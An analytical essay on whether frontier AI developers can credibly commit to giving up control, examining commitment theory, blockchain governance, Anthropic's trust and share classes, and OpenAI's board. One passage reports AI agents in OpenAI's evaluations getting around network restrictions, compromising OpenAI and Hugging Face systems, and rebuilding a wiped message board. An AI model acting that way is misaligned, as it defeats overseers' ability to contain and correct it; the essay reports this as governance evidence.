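# Whether AI developers can credibly commit to giving up control of systems they built

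## What it means to give up control, and what makes the promise believable

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each decides largely by itself how its systems behave, who may use them and when a new version replaces an old one. Some have promised to share this power, or to let outsiders check how they use it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), the head of OpenAI, wrote that democratic processes, and not AI laboratories alone, need to settle the key decisions about AI. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that five months later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and that Altman committed OpenAI to the same step.

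The wording of such promises matters. Altman also wrote that OpenAI must be ready to update its positions, promised to be open about when, how and why its principles change, and said he could imagine periods of trading some of users' empowerment for more resilience. OpenAI therefore keeps control of the amendment rule, which sets who can change or end an arrangement and by what majority. Amodei's pledge concerns inspection, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Inspection still helps because outsiders can punish a broken promise only if they notice it.

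A commitment is credible when others have reason to believe that the promiser could not break it later, would be stopped from breaking it, or would lose too much by trying. Whether a developer's promise to give up control is credible depends first on what the developer controls.

### What a developer controls

Control means the power to decide how to train, change, deploy or shut off a system, or to choose the people who decide. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which is the ability to monitor, constrain or stop the system, from institutional control, which requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should do so. A developer can give an outside body a vote on shutting down a model while the developer's engineers remain the only people who can shut it down.

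AI developers currently hold nearly all the control over the systems they build. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), frontier laboratories modify their own systems and set the scope of their own safety policies, and people affected by a deployment cannot contest it. But a developer can give up one part of this control and keep the rest.

| Part of control | What its holder can do | What a developer keeps after giving up only this part |
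|---|---|---|
| The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Run the model, copy it, alter it by further training | The next model, which may soon make the old weights obsolete |
| Training of the next version | Decide what the successor can do and how it behaves | The current model and its users |
| Deployment and updates | Grant or refuse access, change the model's behaviour, switch the service off | The means to train another model and launch it separately |
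| Computing power | Train and run models at scale, or deny others the machines | Weights, staff and know-how, all of which can move to rented machines |
| The name | Tell users which version is the genuine one, and keep their custom | Everything technical |
| The choice of directors | Appoint and dismiss the people who take all the other decisions | Daily management, until new directors replace it |

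Control of a company depends on who supplies its money and computers as well as on who chooses its directors. Directors can in principle order everything else, but they need those resources to carry out their decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it in commitments that stretch years ahead. Anyone who can withhold resources on that scale can influence the company's decisions, even if its charter gives them no such power.

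### Transfer, dispersal and destruction

A developer can give up any of these parts of control in three ways. The first is to transfer it to another body, such as a foundation, a regulator or, in Anthropic's case, a trust with the power to choose directors. How much control the developer gives up then depends largely on whether that body can act against the developer's wishes and on who can take the power back.

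Dispersal spreads decisions across so many people that no small group can make them alone. It works only if those people take part. If most don't, recentralization follows, meaning that decisions return to a few people after the founders have formally spread them out.

The developer can also destroy its own ability to control the system. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gave the example of two countries that want to keep an island out of military use and may have to destroy its usefulness to do so. Publishing a model's weights comes close to this, because nobody can recall the copies that strangers have downloaded. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes AI hardware that would limit its owner's control temporarily. The owner could commit a device to a set of rules that even the owner could not revoke for a fixed period, and the device could prove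 this to other parties. Owners would promise to renew the commitment well before it expired, so that a failure to renew would serve as a warning.

### The commitment problem

Schelling's essay is the classic treatment of why promises are hard to make. A kidnapper may want to release a prisoner, who would gladly promise silence in exchange. But neither can find a way to make the promise binding, because a freed prisoner has every reason to talk. Schelling uses the same reasoning to explain why the law grants companies a "right" to be sued. Companies benefit from this apparent burden because the threat of punishment makes their promises believable. Without it, nobody would lend to a company or sign a contract with one.

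However, contracts can be weaker than they look. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to convince the seller that $16,000 is the limit. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 by paying more. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The seller then negotiates with the third party instead of the buyer. If the buyer had made bets with many people, the cost of bringing them all into the negotiation might have been prohibitive. A developer's promise to a single trustee or partner has the same weakness, because it holds only as long as that party is unwilling to release the developer.

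Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a promise can lack credibility even when everyone shares the same goals and nobody intends to cheat. Suppose society is better off with no houses on a flood plain, and the government announces that it will build no dams there. If people believe this, they stay away. But they can work out that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government's best policy will be to protect them. So they build houses there, and the government then builds the dams.

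In the formal version, people choose their actions x₁ in the first of two periods, based on the policy π₂ they expect in the second. A government planning in advance considers how π₂ will affect x₁. By the second period, x₁ can no longer change, so the government ignores that effect and a different π₂ looks best. The two choices of π₂ are the same only if expectations about π₂ do not influence x₁, or if changes in x₁ do not affect welfare. Kydland and Prescott stress that this can happen even if the policymaker is neither stupid nor evil.

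A developer that promises to give up control of a system gets most of the benefit early, when the promise attracts researchers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere and reassures customers and regulators. Once these groups have made their choices, keeping the promise means losing control of the system for much less in return.

Such promises can still be sincere. In another of Kydland and Prescott's examples, a ruling majority of workers might rationally choose a constitution that stops it from seizing capitalists' wealth, because savers who feel safe invest more, which raises wages. Kydland and Prescott suggest making policy rules slow and difficult to change "in all but emergency situations". That exception is a problem because the temptation to break a rule is likely to be greatest in an emergency.

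### When a promise holds

A simple condition captures most of this. Let G be what the developer would gain by retaking control, L what it would lose if others blocked or punished the attempt, and p the chance that they do. The promise holds if

p × L ≥ G.

In an invented example, a developer that breaks its promise in calm times gains G = 10 and has a probability p = 0.5 of losing L = 30. The expected loss of 15 exceeds the gain, so the developer keeps its word. In a crisis, control is worth more, so G rises to 40, and p falls to 0.3 because the people who would normally resist may hesitate, or may even want the developer to step in. The expected loss is now 9, which is less than the gain, so the developer breaks its promise.

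Better enforcement alone would not make the promise credible, because with the penalty L at 30, even certain punishment is smaller than the developer's gain from breaking it. If the probability of punishment p is 0.3, the penalty would have to exceed 133. Even in the calm case, the promise fails if p drops below one third.

The condition is crude because it counts the whole of G as the developer's gain even when the attempt fails. If a blocked attempt gains nothing, the requirement becomes p × L ≥ (1 − p) × G. It is still met in calm times (15 against 5) and still not met in the crisis (9 against 28). A harder problem is that nobody observes p or L directly. The developer acts on its own estimates, while outsiders have to use theirs to decide whether to believe the promise.

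There is reason to expect enforcement to become less likely when it matters most. Schelling observed that if a threat's limits are vague, both sides will want to avoid the unpleasant consequences when the time comes to enforce it. The remedy is to leave the enforcer as little discretion as possible.

L, the loss from breaking a promise, is often a loss of trust. In Schelling's account, many agreements hold only because future dealings are worth more than the immediate gain from cheating. If this is true for every party with power, the agreement needs no outside enforcer. The parties can also build up such an agreement gradually. For example, two people who each agree to give a million dollars to charity if the other does can pay in small instalments, so that neither ever risks much. A developer could likewise hand over control in stages. This method suits a company that expects to need its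 partners for decades much better than one that is near bankruptcy or expects a decisive lead over its rivals, because those companies have less future trust to lose.

If a developer destroys its ability to control a system, the inequality no longer applies, because the developer cannot attempt to retake control however large G becomes in a crisis. The standard illustration, which *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* applies to bargaining between future AI systems, is a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel. This works only if the other driver sees it go and there is no spare. A developer that deletes its copy of a model but keeps its staff and machines can train another. The cost of rebuilding then replaces p × L, and a large enough G will exceed it.

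Destroying the means of control makes good interventions impossible along with bad ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI rebuilt the service that the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. OpenAI struggled to contain the agents even with full technical control, and a developer that had given up that control could not have intervened at all.

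### Why blockchains are useful evidence

AI developers have made few promises to give up control that are old enough to judge, but blockchain projects have made many. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep at once. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) likens it to a public bulletin board where users can add messages but not remove them. The messages can transfer digital money or run small programs called smart contracts.

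Developers write and maintain the software. Validators, or miners in Bitcoin's case, are paid to check new entries and add them to the record. Token holders own the units that the system issues, and in many projects they vote in proportion to their holdings. Bitcoin's users, by contrast, have no influence over who becomes a core developer, though they can push the price up or down, according to *Decentralization and Governance in IoT* (2026). People who disagree with the developers can fork the system, copying it and carrying on under different rules or leaders.

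Blockchain records are public, so researchers can count votes and read the rules without relying on founders' accounts. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines the code of 48 organisations on the Ethereum blockchain that token holders govern by vote. In 32 of the 36 that require holders to register before voting, less than half of the eligible tokens had been registered. Earlier research cited in the paper found that in most such organisations, three accounts held over half of the votes cast. Pahari and colleagues attribute part of the concentration to rules adopted for good reasons, such as registration, which is meant to improve security, and delegation, which is meant to raise turnout.

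Informal influence is harder to trace than formal control. In *Defining DLT Immutability* (2025), a survey of people who run blockchain computers, one operator said that Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin unofficially has the final word on its software, and added that no one who creates such projects actually wants to cede power. An operator in *Decentralization* (2025) warned that validators who depend on tokens assigned to them by the founding team tend to follow its wishes, so a long list of validators is weak evidence that the team has given up control. These are individual opinions, but they concern a kind of influence that a count of votes would miss.

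The Ethereum Foundation (2026), the non-profit that first steered Ethereum, offers perhaps the closest parallel to an AI developer's promise. Its mandate commits it to reducing its relative influence until Ethereum passes a "walkaway test", which requires that the system could keep working and evolving even if the Foundation and today's core developers disappeared. The mandate also lists crisis coordination among the tasks that the Foundation keeps until others can reliably do them.

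The comparison between blockchains and AI is weakest on enforcement. On some blockchains, a successful vote changes the running code automatically. Allen and colleagues note that a vote can't do this to an AI model, because the model runs outside the blockchain. Developers would have to prove that they had trained the model as voters decided, and the methods for proving this fall far short of what the most advanced models require. Dissenters can also fork a blockchain by copying its software and history, but critics of a closed AI company can't do the same because they have neither its model weights nor its machines. Allen and colleagues also doubt that established AI developers have much commercial reason to give up control unless regulators or competitors press them. Blockchains are therefore better evidence of how founders behave after promising to step back than of which mechanism would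 make an AI company keep its promise.

Four views compete over which promises deserve belief:

- Law can bind a developer, because courts, trustees and directors with legal duties will block a breach or make it too costly.
- Power returns to whoever the system depends on for money, computing power or skilled staff, whatever the legal documents provide.
- Only giving up the capacity to control binds, because a large enough crisis will tempt a developer to use any power it can still recover.
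- Someone should keep a limited emergency power, meaning authority to act outside the normal decision procedure during a crisis, because a system that nobody can correct is itself a danger.

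## The view that law can bind a developer: Anthropic's trust and share classes

The view that law can bind a developer has one elaborate test case, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Since 2023 the company has given a group of outsiders the right to choose a growing number of its directors. It kept that arrangement when it listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, but it also gave its seven founders a majority of the ordinary shareholder votes.

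### The designers' case

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), explains the reasoning behind Anthropic's structure. Morley is a law professor at Yale, and Berger and Simmerman are partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. All three advised Anthropic on the design, so they write as its advocates. They report that the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful before laws and norms caught up with the companies building it. The founders also believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it led commercially, which meant taking investors' money. The structure therefore had to commit the company to safety and still let investors profit.

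As Anthropic explained in 2023, ordinary company law lets stockholders elect, remove and sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock. Both push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. Customers and suppliers can negotiate terms that reflect what a deal costs them, but the general public has no contract with an AI developer and cannot charge it for the risks it creates. Anthropic responded by changing who elects the directors, so that most of them would answer to people with no financial stake in the company.

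This approach suits what courts are good at. A judge would struggle to decide whether a developer had released a model responsibly, but could much more easily decide who owns a share and whether its owner validly elected a director. The design replaces a vague promise about safety with a precise right to appoint directors, which leaves the enforcer little discretion, as Schelling advised. It also doesn't depend on the founders staying sincere, since a founder who changes course still faces directors whom someone else chose.

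But a court can only make sure that the trust's directors take their seats. It will not make them vote for caution.

### The legal devices

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance stockholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the share sale, gives the purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

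On its own, this form protects directors who already want to be careful. If a board delays a model for six months, loses billions in revenue and faces complaints from stockholders, the directors can reply that they were balancing the interests the law tells them to balance. But a board that releases the same model at once can give the same reply. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the form gives directors latitude without making them accountable to anyone except stockholders.

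The second device is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, whose trustees must pursue a goal instead of serving particular people. It has no beneficiaries who can sue, so somebody else has to enforce it. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement gives this role to the company, which the trust oversees, and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough. They don't list members of the public among the enforcers, although the trust exists for humanity's benefit.

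The trust has seats for five voting trustees. Anthropic's board picked the first group, and sitting trustees choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms, and their colleagues decide whether to keep them. They may ask the company for information, though Morley and colleagues note that the company can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

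The trust gets its power from a special share, called Class T, that lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. The share has no economic rights, including dividends, so the trustees gain nothing when the company's value rises. Anthropic can issue other shares without weakening the trust's power, because the right to elect directors belongs to the Class T share itself and isn't a percentage of all votes. The company phased this power in, first letting the trust elect one of five directors and then adding seats as time passed or the company raised set amounts of money.

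A supermajority threshold prevents a bare majority of stockholders from changing the arrangement. If a change needs 85% of the votes, stockholders with slightly more than 15% can block it. A high threshold also makes mistakes in the arrangement harder to fix.

The last device, a staggered board, will take effect only if the founders lose their special share. Directors will then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, so an outsider will normally need two annual elections to win a majority. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the listing, notes that companies once favoured staggered boards as a defence against hostile takeovers, but that most large American companies have since adopted annual elections to make directors more responsive to stockholders.

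### Who can appoint, block and remove whom

Anthropic now has five classes of stock. The public bought Class A, which carries one vote per share. Class N carries the same financial rights but no votes, except where the law requires them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Class N holders include Amazon and Google, and that their shares become Class A if they sell them to a buyer with no ties to them. The company's Public Benefit Fund holds another 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of Anthropic.

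The founders' power comes from a single Class F share held by a company called the Founder LLC, whose initial members are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the five other founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. It has no economic rights, and new stock can't dilute it. It lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

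Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which also have no economic rights and carry votes only on limited matters, described by Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, as specified protections. The votes reportedly include one on a single designated director. That vote can hardly be an independent right to fill a seat, since Popular AI also finds that the trust and the Founder LLC can together elect the whole board. An employee who goes to work for a competitor loses the shares, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

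| Who | Can appoint | Can remove | Can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trust (one Class T share) | A majority of directors; new trustees | The directors it appointed | Company decisions, by way of the directors it appointed |
| The Founder LLC (one Class F share) | The remaining directors | Those directors, by voting them out | Any resolution put to stockholders generally |
| Class A stockholders | Nobody, while the founders agree among themselves | Nobody, on the same condition | Nothing, on the same condition |
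| Class N stockholders | Nobody | Nobody | Only matters on which the law gives them a vote |
| Employees (Class E) | Nobody on their own | Nobody on their own | Changes to certain protections |
| The board | The chief executive | The chief executive | Management's plans |

The percentages of Class F and Class T can't be added together because Class F counts in votes of all stockholders, while Class T counts only in choosing its own directors. A founder with 50.1% of the general vote therefore can't use it to dismiss a director the trust has appointed.

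### Three disputes

Suppose the trustees believe a new model is too dangerous to release, but the founders want to release it. The trustees cannot forbid the release, because the prospectus, Popular AI reports, expressly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They can, however, replace the directors they chose with people who share their concern. Those directors hold four of the seven seats, so they can outvote the rest, order a delay, and dismiss the chief executive if the order is ignored. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to prevent this.

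This works only if the trust has filled its board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out on 7 October 2026 that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. The charter at that time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so he would have had the deciding vote if the board had split three to three, even though the trust was entitled to choose a majority of the directors.

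The founders have a stronger way to resist the trust even if every seat is full. Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees could therefore stop founders who want to break a promise, if they were willing to oppose the people who manage them. The trustees would have to persuade the employees to do so, though they neither hire nor pay them.

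In a second dispute, the trust's directors withdraw a product that earns a large part of the company's revenue, and investors want it back. If all Class A stockholders vote together, they have 49.9% of the vote against the founders' 50.1%. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that these holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote. Amazon and Google can't help them with the Class N shares, which have no ordinary vote, and selling those shares to someone who could vote would still leave the Class A total at 49.9%.

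Investors have other options. A large enough group of long-standing stockholders can go to court if the trustees have broken the terms of the trust, though withdrawing a profitable product for safety reasons looks much more like serving the trust's purpose than breaching its terms. Investors can also sell their shares or refuse to provide more money. A company that needs tens of billions of dollars for computers has to take the possibility of refusal seriously, whatever its share classes provide.

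The third dispute is among the founders. A majority of those still in the LLC directs the Class F share. If they can't agree, its votes generally follow the proportions in which Class A stockholders vote, so the decision passes to those stockholders, who include the founders. For example, if Class A votes 60 to 40 for a resolution, the founders' 50.1% splits into 30.06% for and 20.04% against, and the resolution passes with 60% of the total.

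Seven founders choosing between two options cannot tie unless someone abstains, but six can split three to three. The faction that expects public stockholders to support it then has a reason to refuse any compromise, because a deadlock gives it what it wants. Under the rule for ending the founders' power, as few as three founders can also keep the Class F share in effect, and two of those three can direct it. Two people could therefore control a majority of the votes at one of the world's most valuable companies, even after giving away nearly all their stock.

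None of this removes the directors the trust has chosen. A split among founders makes it easier for the trust to prevail, because the founders would struggle to organise an override together and a divided management would be poorly placed to ask employees to support one.

### The amendment rule and the kill switch

All these powers depend on the amendment rule. The lawyers who designed the structure wanted it to survive pressure but didn't want to make an untested arrangement permanent. Morley and colleagues describe three routes in the 2023 documents for making a significant change to the trust or its rights:

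- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on it.
- The trustees and the company's directors could agree on it, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could make the change without the trustees' consent.

The third route is what critics call the kill switch, though it would remove the guardians of the company's mission, not shut down an AI model. Morley and colleagues call it a failsafe that protects stockholders from the trustees. The required majority was to grow over time, on the theory that the company would learn from experience and that commitment would become more necessary as its technology became more powerful.

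This ordering is a sensible way to handle the commitment problem because it leaves room to correct the design early, when the stakes are low, and closes most of that room before the temptation to undo it becomes strong. The exact figures matter a great deal, but Anthropic's 2023 announcement did not give them. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a machine-generated entry and so only weak evidence, gives a threshold of 75% of voting power until November 2025. It also mentions an alternative route through majorities of the founders' stock and the investors' preferred stock. A reported threshold of 85% for the following period would fit the designers' plan.

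Outsiders could not check this before the listing. loops examined the charter as it stood in September 2026 and found no provision that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. loops inferred that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

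Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 to its registration statement, Rijo reports. The filing made the trust agreement public, so investors could read it before they bought shares.

The evidence suggests that some way to override the trust survived the listing. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic writes that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the company's directors, which leaves room for exceptions. KSL reports that the filing also provides for the Class T stock ceasing to exist. Since that stock has no expiry date, someone would have to act to end it. Mowshowitz found that the founders and employees could overrule the trust if they acted together.

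It is less certain that outside investors can still use the 2023 kill switch on their own. The 85% figure is from before the listing and shouldn't be taken as the current rule. The majority required today depends on the wording of Exhibit 99.1 and the new charter, particularly on which votes count toward it.

The effect of a hypothetical 85% rule could depend on which votes it counts. If it counts all general votes, including the founders' 50.1%, investors can never reach the threshold without the founders. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A vote. At the older threshold of 75%, they would need only about half of the Class A vote.

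In the second version, the rule counts only Class A shares, not the founders' special share. Investors could in theory remove the trust over the founders' objections, but the founders would have a large part of the 15% needed to stop them. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. If 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, the seven founders hold roughly 10% of it, and a larger fraction of Class A, because that class excludes the stock held by Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under agreements that Rijo describes as irrevocable. The founders' blocking power would shrink as they gave their shares away, unless the recipients signed similar agreements.

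Under the first version, investors can no longer use the kill switch against the trust without the founders' help. Whether this makes Anthropic's promise stronger depends on whether one expects investors or the founders to break it.

### Whether the trust has real power

Secrecy was one of the main reasons critics worried that the trust might be powerless. For three years, Anthropic asked people to rely on a safeguard without letting them read the terms for removing it. loops argued that the company's stated purpose gave the public an interest in those terms. Their publication has answered this complaint, though it came with a legally required disclosure to investors, not in response to the earlier requests.

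The trustees' power to stop decisions is also in doubt. Bilanz describes the trust as able to block important decisions, but the 2023 documents gave it a weaker right, to advance notice of certain actions. Examples in loops include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to act through their directors, but they have to persuade or replace those directors before the company goes ahead. The two accounts are compatible if "block" means blocking through the board, but in a fast-moving crisis the trustees might not have time to do that.

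It also matters who the trustees are. The first five included Paul Christiano, the founder of an AI alignment research organisation. According to Lichtenberg, the four serving at the time of the filing were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz judges that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, which supports this judgment. But someone who has run a central bank through a financial crisis may resist a powerful chief executive better than a technical expert would. In its description of the trust, Anthropic promises both kinds of expertise.

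The people around the trust are not all independent of the founders either. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some usual requirements. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the board's nominating and governance committee. The trust still makes the final choice of most directors, but nominating committees usually find and vet candidates, and trustees with other full-time jobs may rely on that work.

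The most serious criticism is that founders and employees can overrule the trust together. Schelling's house buyer had the same problem, since the third party could agree to cancel the bet. Here the founders would need their employees to release them. Employees depend on the founders for their jobs and promotions, many are likely to hold stock, and they forfeit their Class E shares if they leave for a competitor. This last rule keeps rivals from gaining influence over Anthropic, but employees who quit in protest to join another AI company also lose their vote on the issue.

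Still, thousands of people are harder to persuade than one trustee. Many joined because of the company's stated mission, and founders who asked them to strip the trust of its power would have to explain why, probably in public. The trust is a much better safeguard if overriding it takes an open campaign among the staff than if seven people can arrange it privately. How much better depends on the share of employee votes required.

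Anthropic's replies to such criticism have changed over time. In 2023, it called the trust an experiment, said that it was not ready to present it as a model for others, and defended the failsafe by arguing that new structures are rarely right at the first attempt. It also said that it expected the trust to deal with extreme events rather than daily decisions, for example by ensuring that leaders had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing them to market. On this account, a trust that seems inactive in ordinary times may be working as intended, but a powerless trust would look the same until an extreme event occurred.

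When Bernanke joined, Anthropic (2026) described the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI, and stressed that trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no equity. The company has also begun to report annually on its conduct. In Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei writes that nobody should have to take its progress on faith, and the report ends with a commentary from the trust. Regular reporting makes a broken promise easier to notice, but Anthropic writes most of the report itself.

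In the listing documents, Anthropic defends the founders' votes by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in KSL). It says the provisions for ending Class F and Class T preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change. If someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose. But this is weaker protection than the trust, and Anthropic itself thought in 2023 that the public benefit form was not enough.

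### Giving up control or keeping investors out

The structure gets most of its power by taking it from investors. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' shares were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders, and that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before. The listing therefore increased the founders' formal control. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked stockholders to approve the new class.

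Founder control of this kind is common in the technology industry. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic differs in that its founders don't choose the whole board. With 50.1% of the votes and no trust, they could elect all seven directors. They elect only three under the trust, so they have given up the right to choose a majority of the directors who supervise them. No public investor forced them to keep that concession.

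The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. This weakens one motive for breaking the company's promises, since they would keep less of any profit. But the Class F share preserves their voting power however much they give away, so they could end up with majority control and only a small financial stake in the company. Ordinary investors dislike that combination because a controlling owner with little money at risk is harder to discipline. It might be an advantage for a company that promises to put safety ahead of profit, as long as the founders use their votes to keep that promise.

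Shielding a company from investors can help it keep a promise, because investors are often the ones who want it broken. Anthropic's structure is close to the strongest protection that company law offers against stockholders forcing a careful management to rush. It protects much less against the founders changing their minds, because they manage the company, hold a majority of the general votes, and need only the support of their staff to overrule the body that can dismiss them.

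Some of the transfer is also deferred. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until enough of them have left, and the trust to run it after that. The founders have thus made a fairly credible promise about what will happen after they leave, but it covers little of the next few years, when the most important decisions may be made if Anthropic is right about how fast AI is advancing.

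The trust's rights also cover board seats, not company policy. Anthropic could drop its commitment to pause development unilaterally, as it did in February 2026, without changing the trust agreement. A director appointed by the trust might have thought that decision wise. The law can guarantee someone other than the founders the right to object, but the company's need for money and computers can still override the objection. The exhibits to the same filing show that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and the trust's single share gives it no power to make Google pay.

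## The view that power returns to whoever the system depends on: OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

A trust can appoint directors, but it can't make anyone provide them with computing power or work for them. A developer's funders, computing providers and skilled staff can often withdraw within days, without winning a vote. Directors who know this avoid decisions that would provoke a withdrawal, and control moves to those the developer depends on.

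OpenAI is the best-documented test of this view. A nonprofit has formally controlled it since 2015, while it grew from a donation-funded laboratory into a company worth $852 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The nonprofit's board once used its most important power by dismissing the chief executive against the wishes of the staff and the main investor, but it backed down within days.

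### Why a board gives way

Even directors who care only about the mission can have reason to give way to staff. In an invented example, such a board values the company at 60 under a chief executive it distrusts, at 100 under a better one, and at 5 without its staff. The staff threaten to leave if the board dismisses the chief executive, and the probability that they would is q. Dismissal has an expected value of 100(1 − q) + 5q, which exceeds 60 only if q is below about 0.42. A board that puts the chance of a walkout at 45% should therefore back down, even though it thinks the staff are probably bluffing.

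A board might be more willing to accept an empty company if it considered the company dangerous. But employees who leave together for another firm take their knowledge with them, and the work continues where the board has no authority.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's 2025 survey of AI law, explains why suppliers might use this power against a company's mission. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" for the way public companies shed their social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by dropping those commitments. Each small shareholder may dislike the plan but sells anyway, knowing that one vote will hardly affect the outcome. Directors who want to keep their jobs drop the commitments before a bidder appears. Hart and Zingales suggest taking power away from shareholders,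 for example through special classes of shares, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have done something similar.

The chapter objects that private AI companies had few such shareholders to fear. They did pay employees and suppliers partly in shares, since a young company has little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to it. The chapter calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders". A programmer paid only a salary has some reason to prefer a cautious employer, because they may lose their job if a gamble fails and gain little if it succeeds. A programmer who also holds shares gains more from a success. When OpenAI's staff sold shares to an investment firm in February 2024, the price valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Skilled AI developers can also find new jobs quickly, so they have less to fear from a failed gamble.

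Superstakeholders can stop a company from working, whereas ordinary shareholders who dislike a decision can sell their shares, which does the company little immediate harm. The chapter recounts Altman telling an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI.

The need for capital creates the same problem on a larger scale. According to Lawfare, OpenAI's leaders had concluded by 2019 that even millions of dollars in donations could not pay for frontier models. If only people who expect a return can supply enough money, a company can choose among investors but can't do without them. *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, by the legal scholar Tallarita (2023), draws lessons from the turmoil at OpenAI. According to Board Agenda, it concludes that good corporate governance may help for a while but cannot replace public governance of catastrophic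 risks in the long run.

*Amoral Drift* considers two ways a company could keep the money without the pressure that comes with it. The first is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But whoever measures safety would gain great influence over pay, and such awards usually run for about three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. The second is to sell bonds that the company need not repay if it keeps its social promises, or cheap debt that turns into shares if it abandons them. The company could then pay staff and suppliers in cash, but finding enough buyers for such debt would be difficult.

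Dependence can also be mutual. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that his company had taken on a "massive dependency on OpenAI" for its core technology, GeekWire reports. A supplier in that position can't easily leave either. The dependence view is therefore strongest where suppliers can leave together and continue the work elsewhere.

### Who enforces against the enforcers

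The obvious legal remedy for a board that gives in to pressure, letting someone sue it, may fail if that person also has reasons to give in. *Amoral Drift* points out that the stockholders who can enforce Anthropic's trust might well sue trustees who harmed the company, but would presumably not sue lax trustees who allowed an unsafe but profitable strategy.

Public benefit corporations have a similar gap, because the public has no right to sue their directors, and courts generally defer to directors who decide carefully and without conflicts of interest.

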